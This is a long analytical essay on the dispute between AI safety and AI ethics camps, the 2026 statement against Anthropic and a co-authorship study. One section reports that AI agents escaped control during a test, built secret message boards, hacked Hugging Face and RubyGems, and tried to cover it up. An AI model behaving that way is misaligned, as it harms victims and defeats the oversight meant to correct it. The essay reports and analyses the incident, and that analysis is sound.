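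- **Environmentalism.** Worry about climate change might have distracted people from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Deaths from air pollution have fallen in richer countries, but nobody knows whether they would have fallen faster without the worry about climate.

Each of these is weak evidence, as the author admits. ChatGPT made people more interested in AI in general, so searches for present harms could have risen even if their share of attention fell. Copyright may be an example, since searches for it rose even though, according to the model, interest in existential risk reduced them. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so any effect on funding might not have appeared by the end of 2023.

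A student who surveyed 82 people for a course project found that those who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about biased AI, with a correlation of 0.28. Some participants answered questions about safety first, and others started with bias. Answering the safety questions first did not reduce concern about bias, and it slightly increased support for policies against bias. But each group had only about forty people, so the survey could have missed a small or moderate effect.

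None of this evidence tracks foundations' budgets, lawmakers' working hours or press coverage over several years. The two camps have at least drawn on different funding sources, since DAIR's money came from established foundations, not effective altruism. If Coefficient Giving had never taken up AI, it would more likely have spent the money on malaria or pandemics than on algorithmic bias.

The distraction claim has gained the most support since 2023 from developments in policy. Swoboda and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that politicians were still paying attention to present harms, citing Newsom's deepfake laws and Biden's executive order. Over the next year or so, Britain's AI institute stopped working on bias, the drafters of the European code removed discrimination from the list of risks that companies must always assess, and the International AI Safety Report lost its sections on bias,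 privacy and copyright.

Extinction warnings can't explain all of these decisions. The American government dropped loss of control as well as fairness, and Britain kept child abuse and fraud on its list. The critics' most convincing case is Europe, where the drafters built on companies' own safety frameworks, nearly all of which neglected human rights. But the drafters also had a legal argument, and they wanted companies to sign.

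The Senate's draft AI law, which includes a power to block unsafe models, could provide a much clearer test of whether extinction warnings distract from present harms. If it passes in a form that cancels Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, Congress will have traded protection against a present harm for protection against a future one. The finding that extinction headlines left survey participants just as worried about bias would then matter little.

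### The reverse complaint

Some people who fear catastrophe have the opposite worry, that present harms leave too little attention for disasters that people must prepare for. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 essay, objects to the Nature editorial on these grounds and describes critics who want to push existential risk aside, or into the distant future, in favour of immediate risks. The editorial's headline did ask people to stop talking about existential risk, whereas the 2023 statement on extinction made no such request about bias.

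There is even less public-opinion evidence on this complaint than on the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms, so they could have checked whether those headlines made people less worried about extinction, but their article does not report that result. In the student survey, people who thought about bias first were no less concerned about safety, but this is weak evidence against the complaint, just as the survey is weak evidence against the distraction claim.

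Companies can benefit from talk of present harms too. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who said AI's current problems deserve full attention and was sceptical of speculation about its future abilities. Meta later opposed California's bill on catastrophic risk and refused to sign the European code. Companies also have commercial reasons to deal with some present harms, because customers can embarrass a company over a visible failure in a way they can't over a danger that hasn't appeared yet. Google's chief executive, for instance, called Gemini's inaccurate historical pictures unacceptable.

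The best policy example of present harms and catastrophic risk competing for attention is California in 2024. Governor Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills, several of them on present harms, and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. But he didn't say that he lacked time for both, and a year later he signed SB 53, another bill on catastrophic risk. Industry lobbying explains the veto at least as well as attention to deepfakes does.

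There is also evidence that present harms can get people interested in AI risk in general. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the warnings to their own lives. Concern rose more readily when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. Ten months later, Coxon's post showed that a warning of extinction could reach an enormous audience, but not that its readers would join a campaign. Someone who worries about losing a job won't necessarily support limits on training, either. Max Tegmark's strategy of starting with child safety also depends on concern about a present harm leading to support for such limits.

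Neither complaint has much support from studies of public opinion, though people on each side can cite a few laws or official lists from which their concerns disappeared. Much of the dispute is about the size of the risk. People who think extinction is practically impossible will consider any attention to it a waste, even if it takes nothing from other causes, while those who share Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% will accept a good deal of distraction.

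### The attack on Hugging Face

Both complaints assume that people can tell present harms from future ones. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026 made the two harder to tell apart.

In late July OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face. The attack at first appeared small, involving only a handful of agents. In late August OpenAI published more details, along with a 91-page report by investigators it had brought in from METR, an AI safety organisation. According to Futrelle's summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents had taken part. They had built secret message boards without permission and used them to plan the attack, then to try to cover it up. The investigators reconstructed what had happened from the tens of thousands of messages the agents left there. The agents coordinated well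 and kept trying, but they did not show superhuman intelligence.

Other cases followed, and by mid-September Futrelle had counted four companies hacked by Anthropic's agents and one hacked by Meta's. OpenAI's agents had also attacked a German wiki and RubyGems, which distributes code to programmers across the software industry. Researchers said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems and tried to steal login details, but OpenAI called their actions "benign". OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

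The attack on Hugging Face was a present harm by most of the standards that Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed in 2020. The technology existed, the effects were immediate, the victim was a real company, and investigators could establish what had happened from written records. The exception is scale, because the same behaviour in more capable agents could do far more damage in the future.

The catastrophic-risk camp is most interested in that possibility. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She feared that people might never get such a clear warning again, because future swarms would hide their tracks better and companies might cover up the problem. Marks cited the break-ins as evidence that researchers still can't reliably align these systems, since nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone.

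Gebru's comments suggest a different interpretation. If the systems are "faulty, unreliable" products, then OpenAI is at fault for the attack because it ran software that broke into another company's computers, and existing law should hold it liable. On this view, talk of rogue agents and takeover helps the company present its negligence as something beyond its control. Talia Ringer made a related argument in an opinion piece for Truthout on 28 September, warning against letting companies "launder responsibility for tools they created".

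These interpretations are compatible, since negligence by OpenAI could lead both to a lawsuit and to a more serious escape later, but they favour different remedies. Liability, Gebru's remedy, gives a company a reason to be careful, but a victim usually has to show who did the damage. Hugging Face could do that because the agents left their messages behind. If Cotra is right about future swarms, the next victim may not know whom to sue.

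Cotra also worries that companies will hide what their agents do. AI ethics researchers have had the same worry about the industry at least since Google told Gebru to withdraw her paper. OpenAI chose to bring in METR, but it acknowledged the attack on the German wiki only after Reuters reported it. Both camps therefore have reason to want laws that require companies to disclose such incidents promptly and let outsiders examine the records.

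## The 2026 statement against Anthropic and the split among those who fear catastrophe

Both camps distrust the AI companies, but for years many who fear catastrophe made an exception for Anthropic, whose founders shared their fears. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The centre had also organised the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed. More than 1,000 people signed the new statement within a week, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The share sale still raised a record sum of over $81 billion.

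The split is mainly within the catastrophic-risk camp. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many came from effective altruism. On the day of the share sale, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

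### The accusations and the evidence

The signers' first accusation is that Anthropic is racing to build "recursively self-improving AI", meaning AI systems that do more and more of the work of building their successors. Each generation could then speed up the next, until people no longer have time to check what the systems can do. In September, Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at his own company, and wrote that it "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

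Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute signed, and their institute published a list of evidence the same day. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites a leaked 2023 investor presentation that promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". It also cites Anthropic's filing for the share sale, which discloses that Claude writes over 90% of its own code and that the company "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration by AI. Tegmark accuses the executives of having "two faces" for warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling investors that self-improvement is a competitive advantage.

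Anthropic doesn't hide the basic facts. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of its model training, wrote in July that the models do more of the work every month. The accusation that Anthropic tells investors one thing and the public another is also weaker than the accusation that it is racing. A company that sells shares has to tell investors about its risks, and Anthropic's prospectus warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is much the same warning everyone else read. It is harder for Anthropic to explain why it carries on if it believes that warning.

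The signers also accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" while weakening its safety pledges. Hours before trading began, for example, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, stressed its "safety-first" culture on stage at the Nasdaq exchange. The pledges were in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if its models became dangerous, for instance by helping people to make bioweapons, before the matching safeguards were ready. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the Center for AI Safety's complaint that in February 2026 the company dropped its promises to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

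Anthropic nonetheless kept citing the policy in its defence. When Coxon resigned, the company said the policy sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A policy can do that without promising to stop unilaterally, but few readers of the reply would have noticed the difference.

There is a reasonable case for the change, because if one company stops and the others continue, the danger arrives almost as soon and the company that stopped has less influence over it. But Anthropic has always justified itself by what a spokesperson, speaking to Nolan, called a "race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful and so copy one another's precautions. If this had worked for pledges, rivals would have adopted the promise to pause. Instead, the industry was retreating from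 its pledges, according to the headline of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and Anthropic was now doing the same.

The remaining accusation is that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation". In October, somebody leaked the company's draft of a federal AI law to the press. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and argued that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The Future of Life Institute adds that it would have weakened the states' efforts. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a company long known for promoting safety that was now on the defensive.

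Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft merely put proposals the company had already published into legal language for a few congressional offices. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic would like in law, partly because Amodei's ideas about slowing down were so new. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, writes that Cimino dealt with details and didn't acknowledge the main fault, which lay in the draft as a whole and in the choice to circulate it. In his view, a company that circulates a bill tells legislators what it is asking for, so Anthropic seemed content with a compromise that he would reject. Anthropic promised to revise part of the text.

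Anthropic's record in California supports the accusation less clearly. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that the company publicly opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53. This omits a letter Anthropic sent Governor Newsom after winning many of the amendments it wanted, which said that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain of this. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic weakened the bill and never quite endorsed it, but its main rivals wanted no bill at all.

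None of this shows that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic received the best grade of any company in the Future of Life Institute's own safety index in 2025, though it was only a C+. The statement's introduction concedes that rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". That argument is about honesty and influence, and the signers offer little evidence about whose model is most likely to cause a disaster.

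### Two complaints about the scaling policy

In February, the AI Now Institute criticised Anthropic's scaling policy for nearly the opposite reason. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, says that from its first version the policy focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The article adds that criminals had used Claude in fraud schemes, in attempts to write malware, and in the theft of Mexican government data. Khlaaf says the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

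Tegmark and Hendrycks think Anthropic made a valuable promise and broke it. Khlaaf thinks the promise was about the wrong things, so restoring it would satisfy them but not address most of her complaint. For example, a chatbot error that gave patients the wrong dose of a medicine would never have triggered a pause under the 2023 policy, however many patients it hurt, because the policy dealt with models capable of large-scale disasters.

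Anthropic could answer that a scaling policy is meant to govern when the company trains and releases stronger models, and that it handles fraud and ordinary errors in other ways. It does publish reports on criminals who misuse Claude. But Khlaaf's objection still holds, because the scaling policy was the document in which the company had promised to stop. A harm outside the policy might lead Anthropic to improve a filter or close an account, but not to delay a model.

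The data theft falls under both complaints. It is a present harm because it had victims, and the same skill in a stronger model is one of the dangers a scaling policy is meant to catch.

### What the signers want instead

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signers "a rare coalition", which is hard to dispute. They include Nobel laureates, three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians, a former prime minister of Nepal, and Joe Allen, a longtime contributor to Steve Bannon's programme. Seven of the signers illustrate how widely the group's aims differ.

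| Signer | Main concern | Preferred future for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Superintelligence will kill everyone | A worldwide halt |
| Max Tegmark, Future of Life Institute | Loss of control and concentrated power | No superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, but continued work on tools people can control |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Unreliable systems and exaggerated claims for them | Much stricter regulation, without the talk of extinction |
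| Rumman Chowdhury, founder of Humane Intelligence | Bias and other harm from systems in use | Independent testing and more public accountability |
| Mary Rasenberger, head of the Authors Guild | Unlicensed use of books | Models whose makers ask and pay |
| Thomas Wolf, co-founder of Hugging Face | Closed models in a few companies' hands | Powerful models that anyone can download |
| Guillaume Verdon, founder of the accelerationist movement e/acc | Regulation and centralised control | Faster progress, with as few restrictions as possible |

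These aims conflict directly. Verdon's movement exists to prevent a worldwide halt. If Wolf got his way, thousands of private computers would hold copies of the strongest models, and nobody could recall them. Soares would regard that as worse than Anthropic keeping the models under its control. Rasenberger could be content with a superintelligence whose developer had paid for the books used to train it. Soares has spent his career trying to prevent human extinction by AI, which Marcus considers improbable.

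On one of these questions, Wolf and the other open-model signers have reason to see Anthropic as too restrictive, while Tegmark thinks it isn't restrictive enough. In July, Nvidia's chief executive led an open letter urging the American government not to restrict downloadable models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed it and that Anthropic was the only leading developer to decline.

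They could all sign because the statement demands only that people "reject" Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". A libertarian can take that as an objection to regulation written by a large company, and Soares can take it as an objection to superintelligence. In 2025, people likewise opposed the federal ban on state AI laws for unrelated reasons. The wording may once have been stronger, since the Future of Life Institute's announcement quotes a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence" that is missing from the published text.

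Émile Torres's signature is consistent with Torres and Timnit Gebru's 2023 argument that people who warn about artificial general intelligence and people who build it belong to one ideological family. No company fits that description better than Anthropic, which does both. It is more surprising that Torres signed alongside Soares and Tegmark, who also belong to that family.

According to Constantin, Hendrycks said that the signers "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that has persuaded itself that its dominance serves "the greater good". The phrase recalls his *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026), which attacks utilitarians at AI companies, meaning people who judge actions by the total well-being they produce. He warns that such people might risk human extinction to create a cosmos full of blissful AIs if it would contain more well-being than any human future.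 The complaint is striking coming from the organiser of the best-known warning about extinction, because utilitarian thinking also persuaded many effective altruists to take extinction seriously.

Hendrycks also has a possible conflict of interest, because xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, named him as an adviser when Elon Musk launched it in 2023. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who now runs his own AI company, signed the statement. These ties are a reason to judge the statement by the evidence, most of which comes from Anthropic's own documents, rather than by the number of people who signed it.

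### Build it first, or not at all

After the Future of Life Institute published its 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, Tegmark wrote that the AI safety community had split in two. Some say superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, China or weak regulation, and that their own company or country should build it first and safely. Others say nobody should race to build it, because people could not control it or because whoever did control it would have too much power.

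Tegmark thought the sentence on extinction had hidden this split, since both sides could sign it. The 2025 statement was meant to expose it. He says he invited the head of every leading American AI company to sign, and none did. He also says that someone at a top company told him he would have signed if it weren't for the effect on his career, so a missing signature isn't proof of disagreement. Others asked why the statement didn't define its terms as carefully as a law would. Tegmark replied that lawyers can settle definitions once there is political will for a ban.

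Anthropic makes its case for building powerful AI in Claude's constitution, which Lansing quotes. The document describes the company's existence as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the lead to people who care less about safety. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, adds that refusing to build powerful AI would deprive people of cures or hand the technology to authoritarian governments.

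Anthropic's bet depends on how much a careful competitor speeds up everyone else. In an invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 30% without Anthropic. If Anthropic enters the race, it has an even chance of building the decisive system first, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe falls to 15%. Its entry then lowers the overall risk to 22.5%. But an extra competitor also gives everyone less time. If the added haste raises both the 30% and the 15% by half, the overall risk rises to about 34%, and the world would have been safer without the company. With these figures, Anthropic's entry reduces the overall risk only if the haste increases risk by less than a third.

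Anthropic's harshest critics among effective altruists believe it lost this bet at the start. They argue that rapidly enlarging the GPT models at OpenAI, and then founding a "safety-first" rival that competed on ability, each hastened dangerous AI by more than any later safety work could offset. The Future of Life Institute cites a METR report as evidence that Anthropic's use of AI in research has nearly doubled the speed of development. That supports the complaint about speed, but nobody has measured how much risk the speed adds or how much a more careful winner would remove. Someone who thinks the other companies would have moved just as fast without Anthropic can accept every fact on the list and still think the bet was sound.

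Amodei's further argument for staying near the frontier is that extra time would be more useful now than in 2023. He thinks the six-month pause that Tegmark's institute proposed that year made little sense, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in important ways. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Researchers can see what actually goes wrong by studying current models. Amodei believes that an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels, could greatly reduce the risk.

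This is a good reply to anyone who wants a short pause, but a weaker one to Soares. If the most informative models are the ones just short of lethal, a company has to recognise that point and stop there. Anthropic's staff say they have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and the company has dropped its promise to stop unilaterally. An early halt would also have had some value even with weak models, because governments could have used the time to write laws and develop ways of inspecting data centres.

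Tegmark compares the ban he wants to the rules for medicines. Nobody may sell a new drug until independent experts have seen trials and judged it safe, and people don't consider this hostile to medicine. Under similar rules, he expects companies to build powerful but controllable tools that cure diseases and raise productivity, so the patients Amodei refers to would not have to wait for superintelligence.

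The comparison has two problems. A drug trial exposes a few hundred volunteers, who can stop taking the pills, whereas nobody can try out a superintelligence on a small part of the world. Tegmark himself says it remains controversial whether a superintelligence could ever meet such a standard. If none could, his ban would be permanent. It is also unclear which systems count as controllable tools. Claude began as a chatbot, became a coding assistant, and now does much of the work of building its successor. A regulator who wanted to permit the assistant but forbid the successor would have to draw a line within a single product.

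Some readers of Tegmark's post thought he had the proportions wrong. One effective altruist replied that most of the movement's money, power and influence was on the side of racing, and that they no longer identified with the movement for that reason. Another pointed to an informal online poll of effective altruists. Of the 39 people who voted, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AI with general human abilities, 26% wanted some kind of pause at once, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event occurred. Only 5% wanted to speed up AI in a safe American laboratory. The first critic answered that no large donors or representatives of the main funder had taken part. A poll of 39 volunteers proves little, but both critics could be right, because the members may be more cautious than the people who hold the money.

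### A speed limit for self-improvement

The staff of the AI companies don't clearly belong to either side. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers wanted governments to create the option of slowing down, since competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

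Almost half the signatures came from employees of Anthropic, which the MisAnthropic signers would soon condemn. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved when it had 1,134 names, includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signers were anonymous. Amodei signed, and so did Coxon, who resigned less than two months later.

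Seventy signers left comments. They valued having a choice but agreed on little else. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think progress was dangerously fast yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's aim of building things smarter than humans "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted America to keep its lead. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta was one of the few to mention present-day discrimination and privacy violations, which he listed alongside loss of control.

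In September Amodei went further, writing that the rapid progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that companies must slow down. He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as banks do with some regulators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help, because such agreements may otherwise be illegal. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

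Amodei's essay of 30 November, twelve days after the MisAnthropic Statement, turned this into principles for a law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a wider power to pace development. Amodei wants the government to be able to block risky training. He also suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

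Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. These steps amount to a small unilateral pause, although the company had dropped its promise to make one. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

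Tegmark had associated wanting to build first with preferring voluntary commitments, and not wanting to build with supporting binding law. That association is now much weaker, at least for Amodei, who asks for compulsory audits and a government veto. They still disagree about what happens when a company passes the tests. Amodei's plan would let it train the next model, while the 2025 statement would also require broad scientific agreement and public support before it built superintelligence.

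If AI companies went through five much stronger models and waited 60 to 90 days for each, the waits would add ten to fifteen months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei says would make a great difference. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Soares now leads, thought in 2023 that alignment might need thirty years.

Mowshowitz is most frustrated that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A speed limit could be enough if alignment mainly requires care and competent management, but if researchers don't know how to align AI, careful companies will make the same fatal mistake a few months later.

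### Is the movement one network?

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known version of the claim that all this is a single operation. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the many state AI laws. On this view, safety groups frighten legislators into passing rules that small companies can't afford to follow, and Anthropic profits.

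OpenAI suspected a different organiser, Elon Musk. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, it subpoenaed documents from several non-profit groups that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, who by then worked for the youth group Encode, said OpenAI had asked for his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said OpenAI wanted to know about his funding and whom he had spoken to about its plan to restructure itself, including journalists and congressional offices. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, said the company wanted to find out whether Musk was behind its critics. Calvin and Johnston both said that Musk did not fund them.

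Sacks and OpenAI were unlikely to both be right, since Musk and Anthropic are competitors. Johnston later signed the MisAnthropic Statement, which an agent of Anthropic would be unlikely to do.

The ties that make people suspicious are nonetheless real. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also invested. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving under its old name, is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in 2025. Coefficient Giving has also funded Hendrycks's centre. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues had reason to describe a community that shares money, forums and methods.

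The record of 2026 mostly shows people with ties of money and friendship opposing one another, although such ties could produce a common policy. Tallinn's institute called Anthropic reckless the day before a share sale that would presumably have benefited early investors. Hendrycks organised the attack despite grants from a funder whose main donor had invested in the company. Anthropic's own draft law angered the safety groups that the company was supposedly using.

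The dislike is mutual and older than the statement. In January, Amodei (2026) warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024 and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. The companies also don't lobby as a bloc. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

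Sacks's claim is easier to defend if it is about influence rather than control. Anthropic asks for regulation, and people from the same circles staff the company, the charities and some of the groups that advise legislators. These people can share a fear of catastrophe and help make it respectable in Congress without following a common plan. That would be enough to explain why many state bills resemble one another, but it would not show that the fear is insincere or that Anthropic directs the groups.

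The ties may also matter more than the public quarrels suggest. Hendrycks has said that some groups were afraid to sign the MisAnthropic Statement. He had an obvious interest in explaining the missing names, but his explanation is plausible, since small organisations depend on few donors and their staff may hope to work at Anthropic. If he is right, the network is powerful enough to keep some of its critics quiet, and it contains more disagreement than the list of signers shows, because a group that agreed with Anthropic would have had no reason to fear signing.

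## Who writes papers with whom in safety and ethics research

If some groups were afraid to sign the statement against Anthropic, its list of signers is a poor guide to who would work with whom. Research papers are a better guide, because people normally put their names on work they have done together. Two pairs of researchers have used papers to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are. Both found a wide gap between the fields, but part of the gap comes from their methods.

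### Sorting 6,442 papers

Dani Roytburg of Carnegie Mellon University and Beck Miller of Emory University studied co-authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which they posted in December 2025. They started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI in general and five cover language processing. FAccT and the AI, Ethics and Society conference specialise in ethics. The nearest equivalent for safety is a small conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

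Roytburg and Miller searched these papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "power-seeking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "copyright". That left 11,831 papers, many of them irrelevant. In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but with false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. So they gave each remaining title and abstract to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the paper was mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with nearly all of them.

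However, they went back to the keywords to decide which field each paper belonged to. Papers with only safety keywords counted as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and those with both as mixed. They labelled authors the same way, pooling the keywords from all of a person's papers. They then dropped everyone with only one paper, which removed more than three quarters of the 20,690 authors.

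| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (6,442) | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| Authors with at least two papers (4,564) | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Just over half of these authors have a mixed record, which is surprising in a literature that Roytburg and Miller call "deeply insular". The keywords probably inflate the overlap, because the safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation". Someone who has worked only on fairness could count as mixed after validating a method. The keywords can also miss overlap. A paper about bias that uses no word from the safety list counts as pure ethics, even if its method came from safety research.

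### 83.1%, compared with what?

Their main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that stay within one group. Among the 4,564 authors it was 83.1%.

A figure that high can occur even when people have little preference for working within their own group. Feng and Kirkley (2020), in *Mixing Patterns in Interdisciplinary Collaboration Networks*, studied about 2,000 researchers who work on AI in education. They found that 81% of co-author pairs had the same main discipline, but so did 75% of the pairs who had never written together, because most people in the field were computer scientists. The researchers had only a small preference for co-authors from their own discipline.

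For safety and ethics, the comparison depends on the number of groups. If there are two groups, with 55% and 45% of the authors, two authors picked at random belong to the same group about 51% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). If mixed authors form a third group, the figure falls to about 38% (0.27² + 0.22² + 0.51²), and 83.1% looks even further above chance.

The groups' own rates settle which comparison applies. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. It seems impossible for the overall figure to be higher than both. But a collaboration across the divide lowers both groups' rates, while it counts only once in the total. Out of every 1,000 collaborations, the reported rates imply the following:

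| Collaboration | Number | Counts towards the safety rate | Counts towards the ethics rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 469 | Yes | No |
| Two ethics researchers | 362 | No | Yes |
| One of each | 169 | Yes | Yes |

The safety rate is 469 out of 638, or 73.5%, and the ethics rate is 362 out of 531, or 68.2%. Of 1,000 collaborations, 831 stay within a group, which matches the published 83.1%. The calculation works only if every collaboration falls into one of these three rows, so there were two groups and 51% is the right comparison.

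Someone with a pure safety record and someone with a pure ethics record cannot have written a paper together, because its keywords would have made at least one of them mixed. Each of the 169 collaborations between the two fields must therefore involve a mixed author whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side. They don't explain how they made these assignments. They also describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people "exclusively focused" on one field, which can't be right if half the authors are mixed.

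*Mixing patterns in networks* defines a standard coefficient that puts such figures on a common scale. It subtracts the share expected by chance from the observed share, then divides by the largest difference possible, so random mixing gives 0 and complete separation gives 1. The coefficient is about 0.66 for safety and ethics researchers, slightly higher than the 0.586 for American college football teams, which mostly play opponents from their own conference. It is about 0.24 for Feng and Kirkley's education researchers.

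### Labels that match by construction

Roytburg and Miller tested whether the separation could be due to chance. They randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels within the same co-author network and recalculated homophily, repeating this 1,000 times. Fewer than 1% of the random assignments produced homophily as high as the real figure, so the separation is unlikely to be due to chance. The test allows for some people having far more co-authors than others. It is also common; *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), for example, applies it to race and gender among computer scientists.

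The test works well for race and gender because neither depends on whom a person writes with. In this study, a researcher's label does depend on her co-authors, because it comes from the keywords in her papers, including those she wrote with the person she is being compared to. Co-authors therefore tend to match even if neither considers field when choosing whom to write with.

To see how much this could matter, suppose researchers toss a coin to decide whether each paper will be about safety or ethics. Two of them have three papers each, including one they wrote together, and each is labelled by the subject of most of her papers. Their labels will match 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% if they had no papers in common. If they wrote two papers together, the figure rises to 75%. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in agreement, so the test would show a significant division even though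 the subjects were chosen at random.

This effect alone probably doesn't explain the whole separation, since many of the authors have written much more than they share with any one colleague. But 83.1% should be compared with a figure higher than 51%, and nobody knows how much higher. A better test would label each person in a pair of coauthors using only the papers that the other did not help to write.

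### The best-connected authors

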